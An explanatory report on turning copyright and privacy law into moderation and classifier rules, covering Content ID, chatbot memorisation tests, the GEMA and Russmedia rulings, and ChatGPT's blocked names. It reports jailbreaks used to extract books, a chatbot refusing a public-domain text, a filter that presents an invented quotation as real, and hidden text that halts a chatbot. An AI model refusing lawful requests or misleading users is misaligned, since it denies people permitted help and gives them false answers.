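Germany had already tried to write rules that software could apply. Its Act on the Copyright Liability of Online Content-Sharing Service Providers took effect on 1 August 2021. When a platform finds a match but can't tell whether the use is lawful, it must presume that an exception such as quotation, parody or pastiche applies, and leave the upload online, if the upload meets certain measurable conditions.

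The upload must contain less than half of the other person's work and combine it with other content. The use must also be minor, or the uploader must have marked it as legally permitted. A use counts as minor if it earns the uploader no more than insignificant income and stays within these limits:

| Material | Limit for a minor use |
|---|---|
| Film or other moving images | 15 seconds |
| Sound | 15 seconds |
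| Text | 160 characters |
| Photograph or graphic | 125 kilobytes |

Images are exempt from the condition about using less than half, since half a photograph is seldom much use to anyone.

A hobbyist uploads a one-minute video in which she talks over 14 seconds of a four-minute song that the owner has asked the platform to block. Her use is presumed to be permitted, so the platform must publish the video and inform the owner, who can complain. If she uses 20 seconds, the platform has to tell her about the match and let her mark the use as permitted. If she does, the same presumption applies and the video goes online. Otherwise, the platform blocks it. The presumption never applies to a 14-second extract uploaded on its own, because the extract must be combined with other content. It also doesn't apply to 14 seconds of a 20-second jingle, because that is more than half.

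When the platform finds the match only after publication, the uploader has 48 hours to mark the video, which stays online in the meantime. The platform must have an impartial person decide complaints within a week. It is not liable for infringement while a complaint is pending, but it owes authors payment for uses it publishes under the presumption. A trusted rights holder can have an upload blocked immediately by declaring that a person has checked it, that the presumption is wrong, and that leaving it up would seriously harm the work's commercial value. Platforms must temporarily exclude rights holders and users who repeatedly abuse these procedures.

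The limits determine who has to act, and how quickly, while it is unclear whether a use is lawful. They do not define what is lawful, since a two-second sample may infringe and a critic may lawfully quote far more than 160 characters. They are a useful model for other legal categories because they assign the duty to act by seconds and kilobytes, which software can measure reliably. Some of the limits are crude, especially the one for images, since saving a photograph at lower quality can bring it under 125 kilobytes.

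In the Polish case, the Court of Justice did not rule on the German limits. Those limits apply to users' uploads on sharing platforms and do not protect a chatbot that outputs 160 characters of a song. A platform would also need a different rule for American users, because American courts recognise no such presumption.

### YouTube's 2.5 billion claims

Content ID processed 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. YouTube had approved 7,626 rights holders to use the system, and 4,454 did so. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes, which is about 8.7 million, or one in 290 of all claims. Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time. If an uploader persists, the claimant eventually has to sue or give up. Only 10,698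 claims reached that stage, and fewer than 1% of them, at most about a hundred, led to a lawsuit.

Uploaders rarely dispute claims. Many claims must be correct, because a lot of people use commercial recordings without permission. But disputing a claim takes time, may seem risky, and often gains the uploader little. In over 90% of cases, the claimant leaves the video up and takes the advertising revenue, so someone whose holiday video earns no money has no revenue to lose.

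TorrentFreak reports that uploaders appealed 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID. Part of the gap may reflect worse claims, since YouTube's reviewers believed that more than 6% of the form's requests falsely asserted ownership. But requests made through the form also lead to the video being taken down, which gives the uploader a much stronger reason to object.

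If 5% of Content ID claims in 2025 were wrong (an invented figure), uploaders would have reversed only about 7% of those 125 million wrong claims. The published figures are consistent with that error rate, but also with one below 1%. Even when uploaders won a dispute, the claim may have been valid. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* explains that these disputes usually end because the claimant withdraws or misses the deadline, and a claimant may do either with a valid claim that isn't worth pursuing.

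Commentators have disagreed about these numbers since YouTube first published them in 2021. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* called headlines about millions of false notices incomplete, because a tiny share of an enormous total is still a large number. The EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed the data but objected to YouTube's "spin". It argued separately that Content ID has in effect replaced fair use with rules about how much of a work appears, and that music criticism that includes the songs it discusses has become rare. If so, the system's largest harm may be that people never make some videos, which dispute statistics can't measure.

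A lost appeal doesn't prove that the claim was right. Gault's *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (2026) reports that a company founded last year claimed to own a five-year-old recording by the musician Samantha Shokin. The song, "Bre Petrunko", is a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) says the company used an automated takedown tool. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on Shokin's channel and rejected both her appeals. The company dropped its claim within minutes of a reporter's email. Better audio matching would not have helped, because the false information was about who owned the recording.

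Measuring the error rate requires test uploads whose legal status the researchers already know. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube privately. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They attribute the wrongful flags mainly to "copyright trolls" who make false claims, and the imbalances in enforcement mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use the system. Major labels used it more effectively than independent ones. The share of all Content ID claims that are wrong may differ from 45%, because it also depends on how many ordinary uploads contain protected music.

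Bechtold and colleagues also found that Content ID fails to account for regional differences in copyright protection, although rights holders can set different policies for different countries. A filter that fully supports country-specific rules can therefore still apply the wrong ones if nobody checks the territories and expiry dates that claimants enter.

### Testing chatbots on protected and free books

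A chatbot may have memorised parts of its training data, but there is no upload to compare with a reference file. To test for memorisation, Liu and colleagues assembled 370 texts: 50 bestselling books protected by copyright in most countries, 100 that are unprotected in most countries, 20 protected in only some countries, 100 protected song lyrics and 100 unprotected poems. They used only the first 1,000 words of each. They also tried 76 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's restrictions.

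Liu and colleagues give examples of errors in both directions. Given the first few words of a Harry Potter novel, Llama 3 70B completed the opening sentence. Asked for the first 1,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859, Claude 3 refused, saying this would copy protected material. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I apologize". The ideal refusal rate is 100% for protected books and zero for public-domain books. For the 20 books protected in some countries but not others, the ideal rate depends on where the user is, so one overall rate would be meaningless.

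The SHIELD defence has three stages. An n-gram detector identifies the book, a web search checks whether it is still protected, and the system then either lets the chatbot continue or instructs it to decline. The operator can store the search result for a limited time, so the filter stays fast and still picks up changes in status. For a book like *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the search would also need the user's country.

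MemFree, the alternative they criticise, stops the model from producing any word that would complete a known protected sequence. When a user asked for the first 100 words of a Harry Potter novel, Llama 3 with MemFree copied less but made up the rest, and presented the mixture as the real opening. This reduces copying by giving the user a false quotation, whereas a refusal would at least not mislead them.

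SHIELD dates from 2024, and the models it tested are long out of date. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots from 2025 by giving each the start of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel in near-verbatim passages without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a jailbreak but then produced 95.8% of one book. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%. The developers have since released several generations of models, so these figures are weak evidence about today's chatbots. But the method suggests that a filter should check the total amount a chatbot has recited over a conversation, as well as each answer.

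### GEMA and Getty

Two European courts ruled a week apart in November 2025 on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on, and they reached different conclusions.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich over nine song lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to very simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of a named song. The texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and both sides agreed that OpenAI had used them in training. The court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying, even though GEMA couldn't point to particular data inside the model. It held OpenAI responsible for the answers, not the users who typed the prompts.

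EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges thought the exception so clearly inapplicable that they did not refer the question to the Court of Justice. They found infringement in both the model and its answers, ordered OpenAI to stop and to disclose information, and left damages for later (TechnoLlama, *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*). OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

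Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the generated images because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Getty's remaining copyright argument was that the model was itself an "infringing copy" brought into the country. The High Court rejected this because the finished model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over imitations of its watermark. The Court of Appeal was due to hear its copyright appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

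The two judgments conflict less than the headlines suggested. GEMA showed that the model reproduced nine texts almost word for word, while the London court heard no comparable evidence of memorised photographs and was interpreting a different statute. Neither court suggested that a company may let its chatbot recite protected works. For someone building a filter, the most useful detail is that blocking certain prompts was enough to make Getty abandon a claim. In June 2025, an American judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and also noted that Anthropic had put software between its model and its users to stop infringing answers.

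Filtering a model's answers does not remove the risk in Munich, because the court there found that the model itself infringed copyright, as well as its answers. The finding about the model may not stand. The Munich court mentioned that a Hungarian case pending before the Court of Justice would clarify how EU copyright law applies to language models. In November 2026 an adviser to the Court of Justice suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers, as Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported. The judges don't have to follow their adviser, but developers with European users now have good reason to check answers against news articles as well as lyrics and novels.

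## Turning privacy and data protection law into a labelling rule

A copyright filter can compare an upload with a reference file, but nobody could compile such a file of private facts, because countries disagree about what it should contain. A fact that has appeared in a newspaper can still have legal protection as personal data in the EU, but it usually has little or none in the United States.

### What "private" means in the EU, the United States and Japan

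The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes opinions about someone and a phone number in a public directory. An organisation that uses such data needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. People handling data for purely personal or household purposes are exempt, but the exemption generally does not cover a post that anyone can read.

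Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic and biometric data, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Using this data is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as when the person has explicitly consented or clearly made the information public. Article 10 has separate rules for criminal convictions. Bank and card details, which AILuminate treats as typical private information, are in neither group. Each member state writes its own exemptions for journalism, so the rules for a news report can differ even within the EU.

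The United States has no general federal law of this kind, and its Constitution protects most publication of true information that the publisher obtained lawfully. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the US Supreme Court overturned a damages award against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name, although a Florida statute prohibited publishing such names. A sheriff's department had mistakenly left the name in a report in its press room.

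Other American privacy statutes cover particular sectors or states. The federal health privacy law binds hospitals and insurers, but not a neighbour who posts somebody's diagnosis. The neighbour might still be liable in a civil suit for disclosing private facts if the disclosure was highly offensive and the public had no legitimate interest in it. California's consumer privacy law covers many businesses but exempts publicly available information.

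Like the EU's, Japan's data protection statute lists criminal records and medical history as information requiring special care. Businesses normally need consent to collect it, but not if a news organisation has already published it. Protection against publication comes mainly from the courts, which weigh the person's interests against the public's, as they did in the case of the Okinawa book.

### An old newspaper report of a conviction

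Suppose a newspaper reported the shopkeeper's conviction thirteen years ago and the article is still in its online archive. He can ask for his data to be erased under Article 17 of the GDPR, but the right has an exception for freedom of expression, so his chances depend on whom he asks.

Newspapers can usually keep their archives intact, but in *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights upheld an order requiring the newspaper *Le Soir* to remove a driver's name from the online version of a 1994 report about a fatal crash. The driver had served his sentence and was not a public figure. Five of the 17 judges dissented.

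Search engines have to do more, because the right to be forgotten can cover results for his name even where the newspaper is allowed to keep the article. In *GC and Others v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice said that a search engine dealing with old criminal proceedings should consider how serious the offence was, how much time has passed, the person's role in public life and the effect on him. The shopkeeper would have a good claim, but many people don't. *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (Keller, 2026) reports that claimants have asked Google to remove nearly 7 million web pages from its results, and that Google considered 3.2 million of those requests invalid. Keller was a lawyer at Google in 2014, when the Court of Justice first applied this right to search engines.

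In the United States he could not force anyone to remove the report, though some American newspapers voluntarily take names out of old crime stories.

Japan's Supreme Court has applied a stricter test for removing Google search results than for deleting Twitter posts. In 2017 it refused to make Google remove results about a man's arrest for paying a child for sex, because his interest in privacy did not clearly outweigh the reasons for showing them. In 2022 it ordered Twitter to delete posts about another man's 2012 arrest for trespassing, without requiring his privacy interest to clearly outweigh the reasons for showing them. About eight years had passed, the news reports quoted in the posts were no longer online, and he held no public position.

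| Where the conviction appears | EU | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's archive | Usually stays, though a court may order the paper to remove his name | Stays | Depends on the balance of interests |
| Search results for his name | Probably removed | Stay | Removed only if his interest clearly outweighs the public's |
| A user's post quoting the report | Depends on the balance of interests and on how courts apply the *Russmedia* judgment | Stays | Removed if his interest outweighs the public's |

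A guard model that protects only nonpublic data would allow the report in all nine cells, which is correct for the American column. It would also allow the driver's name in the Belgian case as long as a copy of the 1994 article existed somewhere.

A better definition would not fix this, because a successful erasure request does not change the text of the report. The operator would need a list of granted requests, with the person, fact and country for each. Because the list would show what people wanted hidden, the operator would have to guard it carefully and comply with the GDPR when using it.

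### What Russmedia must check before publishing

In August 2018, someone anonymously posted an ad on Publi24, a Romanian classified ads site, that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The ad used her photographs and phone number without her consent. The site's owner, Russmedia Digital, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A court in Cluj awarded her €7,000. An appeal court reversed the decision because it found that Russmedia merely hosted the ad. On a further appeal, the court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

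On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the site was a controller of the woman's data. A controller decides why and how somebody's data is used, and Korpisaari (2026) explains in *The CJEU’s Russmedia Judgment* that a marketplace can share this role with the user who posted the ad. Russmedia's terms of service let it copy, modify and pass on users' ads, and it decided how the site classified and presented them. As a controller, it could not rely on the EU's protection for hosts, so removing the ad quickly was not enough.

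The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) sets out what an online marketplace must check before it publishes an ad.

| Check | Can a classifier do it from the ad alone? |
|---|---|
| Does the ad contain sensitive data about anyone? | Often, though euphemisms are harder |
| Is the advertiser the person the data describe? | No, the site has to establish who the advertiser is |
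| If not, has that person explicitly consented, or does another exception apply? | No, the advertiser has to supply evidence |

If the answer to the last question is also no, the site must refuse the ad. It must also take technical and organisational measures to stop other websites from copying the sensitive ads it publishes.

Data can be sensitive even if they are false. The ad made a claim about the woman's sex life, so Article 9 applied even though the claim was false. An annotator can therefore answer the first question without investigating the facts, which makes that question easier than the equivalent one in defamation.

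Whether a post reveals sensitive data is still a very broad question. Keller (2026), in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts*, gives examples of posts that could: gossip about a celebrity's pregnancy, a Diwali greeting to someone, and a photograph of a private individual using a wheelchair. A post about another person's HIV status might be a cruel disclosure or a message of support that the person welcomes. A classifier that flagged all of these as sensitive would follow the legal definition fairly closely, but its flags would be useless for deciding which posts to remove.

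### Does this amount to compulsory filtering?

EU law prohibits general monitoring obligations, but the Court of Justice said that the new duties it set out in *Russmedia* did not amount to general monitoring. EU Law Analysis (2025) acknowledges that the judgment does not match industry practice, but describes it as building on earlier rulings about shared responsibility for data.

Critics doubt the Court's statement. Erik Tuchtfeld argues in *A General Obligation to Monitor* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that platforms will have to install AI filters and will block lawful posts when in doubt. He points out that the Court spent 41 paragraphs on users' rights and safeguards before it accepted copyright filters in the Polish case, but did not examine freedom of expression at all in *Russmedia*. Keller adds that a site probably has to review every post to find the sensitive ones, and must then assess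 for itself whether they are lawful, contrary to *Glawischnig-Piesczek*.

The critics are right that, in practice, a site can't pick out sensitive ads before publication without examining the others too, whatever the law calls that examination. It is less clear how many sites have to screen ads this way.

One argument for reading the judgment narrowly is that the ad was plainly unlawful and deeply harmful, and that Russmedia had reserved unusually wide rights over its users' content. On LexBlog, a law firm stresses those rights and the specific facts, and warns against overstating the judgment's value as a precedent. Linklaters' *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms* notes that under earlier rulings a joint controller is responsible only for its own part in using the data, not for everything its partner does before or after.

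Keller wants the judgment limited but doubts most of the arguments for limiting it. Publi24's terms were fairly standard, and YouTube kept the protection for hosts in an earlier copyright case even though it also sorts and recommends videos. The Court's reasoning does not depend on anything specific to advertisements. A more promising basis for limiting the judgment is its requirement that the measures suit the context of the data use and the likelihood and severity of the risks. A recipe site might therefore need to do much less than a dating site.

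Commentators also disagree about whether the judgment still holds under the Digital Services Act, because the Court was interpreting the law that the Act replaced. One view is that the Act's new wording puts it on an equal footing with the GDPR. Loschelder expects the GDPR to take precedence over the Act's protection for hosts, as it did over the old protection.

In May 2026, before the Court of Justice had answered, Hamburg's data protection authority (Der Hamburgische Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, 2026) published an analysis of the judgment's practical consequences that also covers how its principles carry over to social media. The German court's questions in the Künast case give the Court of Justice an opportunity to decide the point for Facebook.

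Until then, a marketplace with European users should probably screen ads for sensitive data and apply the strictest checks where abuse is most likely. Publi24 has a "Matrimonial" section that appears to carry advertisements for sexual services. Requiring proof of identity there would be far less intrusive than requiring it from every advertiser, although it could leave the site holding a list of sex workers. The Court did not discuss the section, so nobody can be sure that this approach would satisfy the Court.

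The site should also record whether it removed an item under data protection law or another law, because the rules on telling users may differ. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users about removals, but data protection authorities and courts have said that the GDPR generally prohibits such messages, at least when search engines remove results.

### False answers as inaccurate personal data

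Article 5 of the GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This gives people a way to complain about a chatbot's false answer without suing for defamation.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons. The privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and adjust its model to produce accurate results about him. It also asked the authority to restrict the use of his data during the investigation and to consider a fine.

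Holmen would have a much weaker claim in defamation, which generally requires that someone other than the claimant has read the accusation. The complaint mentions no other reader, only the harm that could follow if the answer spread in his community. The accuracy principle requires neither another reader nor damage to reputation. In 2024 noyb had filed a complaint over only a wrong date of birth.

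OpenAI warns users that answers may be inaccurate. A similar warning helped it defeat Mark Walters' defamation claim in Georgia, but noyb treats OpenAI's warning as an admission that the model cannot comply with the GDPR's accuracy principle. That claim is somewhat overstated, since the GDPR requires reasonable steps, not perfection.

It is also disputed whether the GDPR applies to invented statements at all. In the October 2026 article *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen suggests that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The answer about Holmen looks factual because it gives his real home town and has a formal tone. If he had asked for a crime story with himself as the villain, the GDPR would probably not apply to the same sentences. An annotator can usually tell the two cases apart from the conversation, but not from the answer alone, so the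 classifier also needs to see the request.

No authority has decided the Holmen complaint. noyb had argued that Norway should handle it because OpenAI's Irish office made no real decisions about the model, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken the lead by June 2025. noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing. The birth-date complaint was also transferred from Austria to Ireland, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed it as pending 19 months after filing.

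heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, and that noyb attributes this to the chatbot's ability to search the web. Searching helps when there is information online about the person. OpenAI had said that it could not correct the wrong date of birth and could only block certain prompts.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not produce the name "David Mayer". It stopped mid-answer, displayed an error message and ended the conversation. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports the same behaviour for the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) also lists David Faber, Guido Scorza and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor.

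The names worked normally for developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. This suggests that the model itself could handle them and that a separate filter in ChatGPT was cutting off its answers.

OpenAI would not discuss individual cases, but *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (The New York Times, 2024) reports that a spokesman said ChatGPT might withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy. The company later said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and fixed the error. The other names remained blocked at the time.

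Hood's case offers the best clue to the filter's origin. In 2023 he threatened to sue because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica found his name blocked a few months later. Turley had also complained publicly, about a false accusation of sexual harassment, but said OpenAI never contacted him. Zittrain said he had not asked for a block. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI answered at least one deletion request by blocking the name, and calls the published explanations speculation. Walters was suing OpenAI at the time, but his name was not blocked.

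A name block prevents the false accusation, but also every accurate answer about the person. ChatGPT could no longer explain that Hood was the whistleblower. Turley complained that the program had defamed him and then "effectively erased" him.

Blocking a name causes problems for people who share it, though they have made no complaint. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. The block also let strangers interrupt other people's work. The engineer Riley Goodside hid the name in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website owner could have used the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

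One namesake, a theatre historian in Manchester called David Mayer, had already faced blocked payments and disrupted travel in his last years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether its error had anything to do with him.

Blocking the accusation instead of the name would avoid most of these problems. In Hood's case, the filter would block only answers saying that this particular mayor took bribes or went to prison. It would sometimes miss a reworded accusation, as filters for equivalent posts do. A temporary name block may still be defensible when a developer has received one credible complaint and needs a fix the same day, provided somebody is responsible for replacing it.

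### What personal-data detectors find

Software that looks for personal data usually combines two methods. For data with a fixed format, it searches for patterns, such as a 16-digit number whose last digit fits the formula card companies use to catch typing errors. For names and places, it uses a trained model, because "Rose Garden" may be a person, a restaurant or a flower bed.

Pilán, Lison and colleagues tested such tools in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark* (2022), using 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Human annotators had marked the details that needed hiding to conceal a particular person's identity. A general-purpose model for recognising names, dates and places found most of these details, but also hid many that could have been left in. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio hid fewer details unnecessarily but missed more of those that needed hiding. A model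 trained on the judgments themselves was much more precise than the general-purpose one. These tools are old, and a current language model would probably do better, but the comparison shows how much the results depend on whether a tool takes into account whom it is meant to protect.

Detectors also miss personal information that a reader can infer. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess facts such as the location, age and income of Reddit users from their comments. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. One comment mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. A search for names or addresses would not flag that sentence. A commercial anonymisation tool reduced the model's accuracy but did not prevent the guesses.

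Even a perfect detector would show only whether a text contains personal data. Suppose that 900 of a news site's 1,000 articles name a living person, and five of those 900 are unlawful (invented figures). A detector that found every name without error would flag all 900, fewer than 1% of which broke the law. Addresses are rarer than names in most texts, but publishing the same address can be lawful or unlawful depending on who does it and why.

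| What happens to the address | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A plumber puts his own on his website | Lawful | Lawful |
| A user gives a chatbot her own so that it can write a letter | Lawful | Lawful |
| A stranger posts a teacher's home address and urges people to frighten her | Unlawful | Probably unlawful, as a threat or harassment or under a state law |
| A data broker keeps listing a New Jersey judge's home after he has asked it to stop | Probably unlawful | Unlawful under a New Jersey statute, which brokers have challenged on free speech grounds |

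A detector's result is therefore best used as the first field of a label. The annotator would then record whom the information concerns, whether that person is the one posting it, whether it is sensitive under Article 9 or concerns a conviction, whether the post presents it as fact, and what the post invites readers to do with it. As with defamation, some answers will be "unknown", often those about consent, the person's public role and the age of the information. The label also needs a field for objections and erasure requests, which somebody has to keep up to date because a request can make a lawful post unlawful. In New Jersey, the broker's listing became unlawful only after the judge had written to the broker and the deadline for removing his address had passed.

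## Choosing between one worldwide rule, the strictest rule and country-specific rules

A company with labelling rules for several countries has to decide which rules apply to which users. It can write its own worldwide rules, apply the strictest law it finds to everyone, or apply each country's law to that country's users. It can also leave defamation, copyright and privacy out of its classifier and wait for notices and court orders. It can choose differently for each of these three categories.

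### The case for each policy

House rules are the simplest to run. A company might prohibit posting a private person's home address or criminal record, whatever the local law. Users can read the rule, moderators in every office learn the same one, and the classifier doesn't need the user's location or the legal elements. In Britain, such a rule can satisfy the takedown duty if it covers everything the criminal law prohibits. But a house rule rarely matches any country's law. A ban on posting old convictions would remove the post about the shopkeeper in California, where it is lawful. A rule allowing anything from a public court file would leave the post up in Japan, even if it is unlawful there.

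A strictest-rule policy satisfies every country's prohibitions, and users can't evade it with a VPN. It works well for child sexual abuse material but would be extreme for defamation. Thailand punishes insulting the king with up to 15 years in prison, and Japan punishes some accurate accusations, so a company that applied both laws worldwide would have to remove a lot of ordinary political reporting. The policy can also break the law. EU copyright law requires large sharing platforms to keep lawful parodies online, so they can't block one in France just because another country has no parody exception. In the United States, the FTC has warned companies against applying foreign speech rules to Americans.

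The UK's Online Safety Act contains a small strictest-rule policy. Ofcom explains that a post can amount to a Scottish offence even if the person posting it, the platform and the reader are all in England. For offences based on recklessness, Scottish law usually applies the standard of what a reasonable person would have realised, whereas English law requires the defendant to have recognised the risk. Ofcom describes such differences between the UK's legal systems as isolated, so the policy probably adds few restrictions for English users.

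With country-specific rules, the company can show the post about the shopkeeper's conviction to readers in California and withhold it from readers in Japan, so neither country imposes its law on the other. But the company has to research and maintain more rules and know where its users are.

Waiting for notices and court orders is often the best policy for defamation, because a court can hear the evidence that a classifier lacks. American, Brazilian and EU law generally permit this, but the victim may then have to find and report every copy. Some companies don't have this option, including large sharing platforms in the EU for copyright and, since *Russmedia*, online marketplaces for sensitive ads. A chatbot operator with German users would also be unwise to rely on waiting after the Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews.

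### How often platforms cite the law

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a reason for each restriction they impose on users in the EU, and to send a record of each decision to a public database. The record shows whether the platform relied on the law or on its own terms, and which countries the decision applies in.

Platforms nearly always cite their terms of service, rather than the law, as the basis for content moderation decisions. *Automated Transparency* (2024) analysed decisions from November 2023 and found that 99.8% were based on terms of service and 0.2%, or 261,458 decisions, on the law. In the first half of 2025, 99% were based on terms of service, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

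Platforms choose which ground to report, so more than one removed item in a hundred may have been illegal. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million decisions by eight platforms in the second half of 2025. LinkedIn and Pinterest said they report content that violates both the law and their policies as a breach of terms. Snapchat and TikTok said that everything they remove on their own initiative breaks their terms, although Snapchat marked 28.9% of those decisions as also involving illegal content. X said that when it acts on its own initiative, illegality is never the ground. Two years earlier, it had labelled all its decisions "illegal content", according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023). A change that large probably reflects how X filled in the form more than what its users posted.

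The minority of decisions that cite the law are more informative about defamation, copyright and privacy. The table uses the November 2023 figures, with approximate numbers calculated from each platform's share.

| Platform | Decisions citing the law | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | 173,000 | Unspecified illegal content (67%), general infringement (30%) |
| X | 49,000 | Adult content (47%), violence and gore (25%) |
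| Google Maps | 22,000 | Defamation (99.9%) |
| YouTube | 11,000 | Copyright (92.5%), privacy (4%) |
| TikTok | 5,000 | Financial crime (47%), hate speech (13%), privacy (7%), defamation (2%) |

The Google Maps figure presumably reflects businesses complaining about reviews. A platform can't use its own rule against insults to decide whether a restaurant poisoned a customer, so it has more reason to turn to the law when someone disputes such a claim. Complaints of illegal content lead to a tiny share of moderation decisions. In the second half of 2025, Facebook recorded 186,213 actions that followed a notice of illegal content, about 0.1% of its decisions. These counts are unreliable, however. Snapchat entered 1,755,538 such actions in the database but reported 2,961 in its own transparency report, while X reported 388,095 and entered none.

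Platforms also rarely limit a decision to particular countries. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) covers 439 million decisions by the same eight platforms between September 2023 and January 2024. Of these, 99.13% applied across the EU or the European Economic Area, which adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The remaining 0.87% was about four million decisions, including 588,000 for Germany alone, 432,000 for France and 323,000 for Italy. Only TikTok, YouTube and X showed much variation between countries.

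Decisions with a narrower scope more often involved people and took longer. When TikTok limited a decision to France, the median delay was more than 30 days. This is consistent with platforms automating their own rules and sending questions of national law to staff, but Papaevangelou and Votta could not determine which types of content had a narrower scope. Some of the four million decisions have little to do with national law, since 197,000 of them covered the whole European Economic Area except Iceland and Norway.

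The database doesn't record whether a platform applied the same decision outside Europe. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), by an American think tank critical of the Act, recommends adding this information. It argues that companies which standardise their practices across countries let the strictest rules prevail, although the Act doesn't require them to remove anything outside the EU. On one day in July 2024, platforms disabled content more often than they removed it. ITIF considers this promising, since a platform can disable an item in one place and leave it up elsewhere. But in the November 2023 data, Google Shopping accounted for 84% of disabled items, so the pattern may mostly concern product listings. For illegal or harmful speech, ITIF found that platforms overwhelmingly chose removal.

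### A comparison with a perfect classifier

Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform shows users 1,000,000 items a day, 100,000 of them in country A. Country A's law forbids 0.5% of items. The law everywhere else forbids 0.2%, all of which country A also forbids. Assume the classifier applies any rule it is given without error.

If the platform applies A's rule everywhere, it blocks 4,500 of the 900,000 items shown outside A. The law outside A forbids only 1,800 of them, so the platform wrongly blocks 2,700. If it applies the laxer rule everywhere, it blocks 200 of the 500 unlawful items in A and misses 300. If it uses a separate rule for A, it makes mistakes only when it gets a user's location wrong. Suppose it treats 5% of users outside A as if they were in A, and 5% of A's users as if they were elsewhere. It wrongly blocks 135 items (0.3% of the 45,000 shown to the first group)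 and misses 15 (0.3% of the 5,000 shown to the second).

| Policy | Wrongly blocked | Missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's rule everywhere | 2,700 | 0 | 2,700 |
| The laxer rule everywhere | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Country rules, 5% of users misplaced each way | 135 | 15 | 150 |

Country-specific rules lose their advantage as the platform gets worse at locating users. If it mistakenly placed 10% of each country's users in the other country, it would make 300 errors, the same number as if it applied the laxer rule everywhere.

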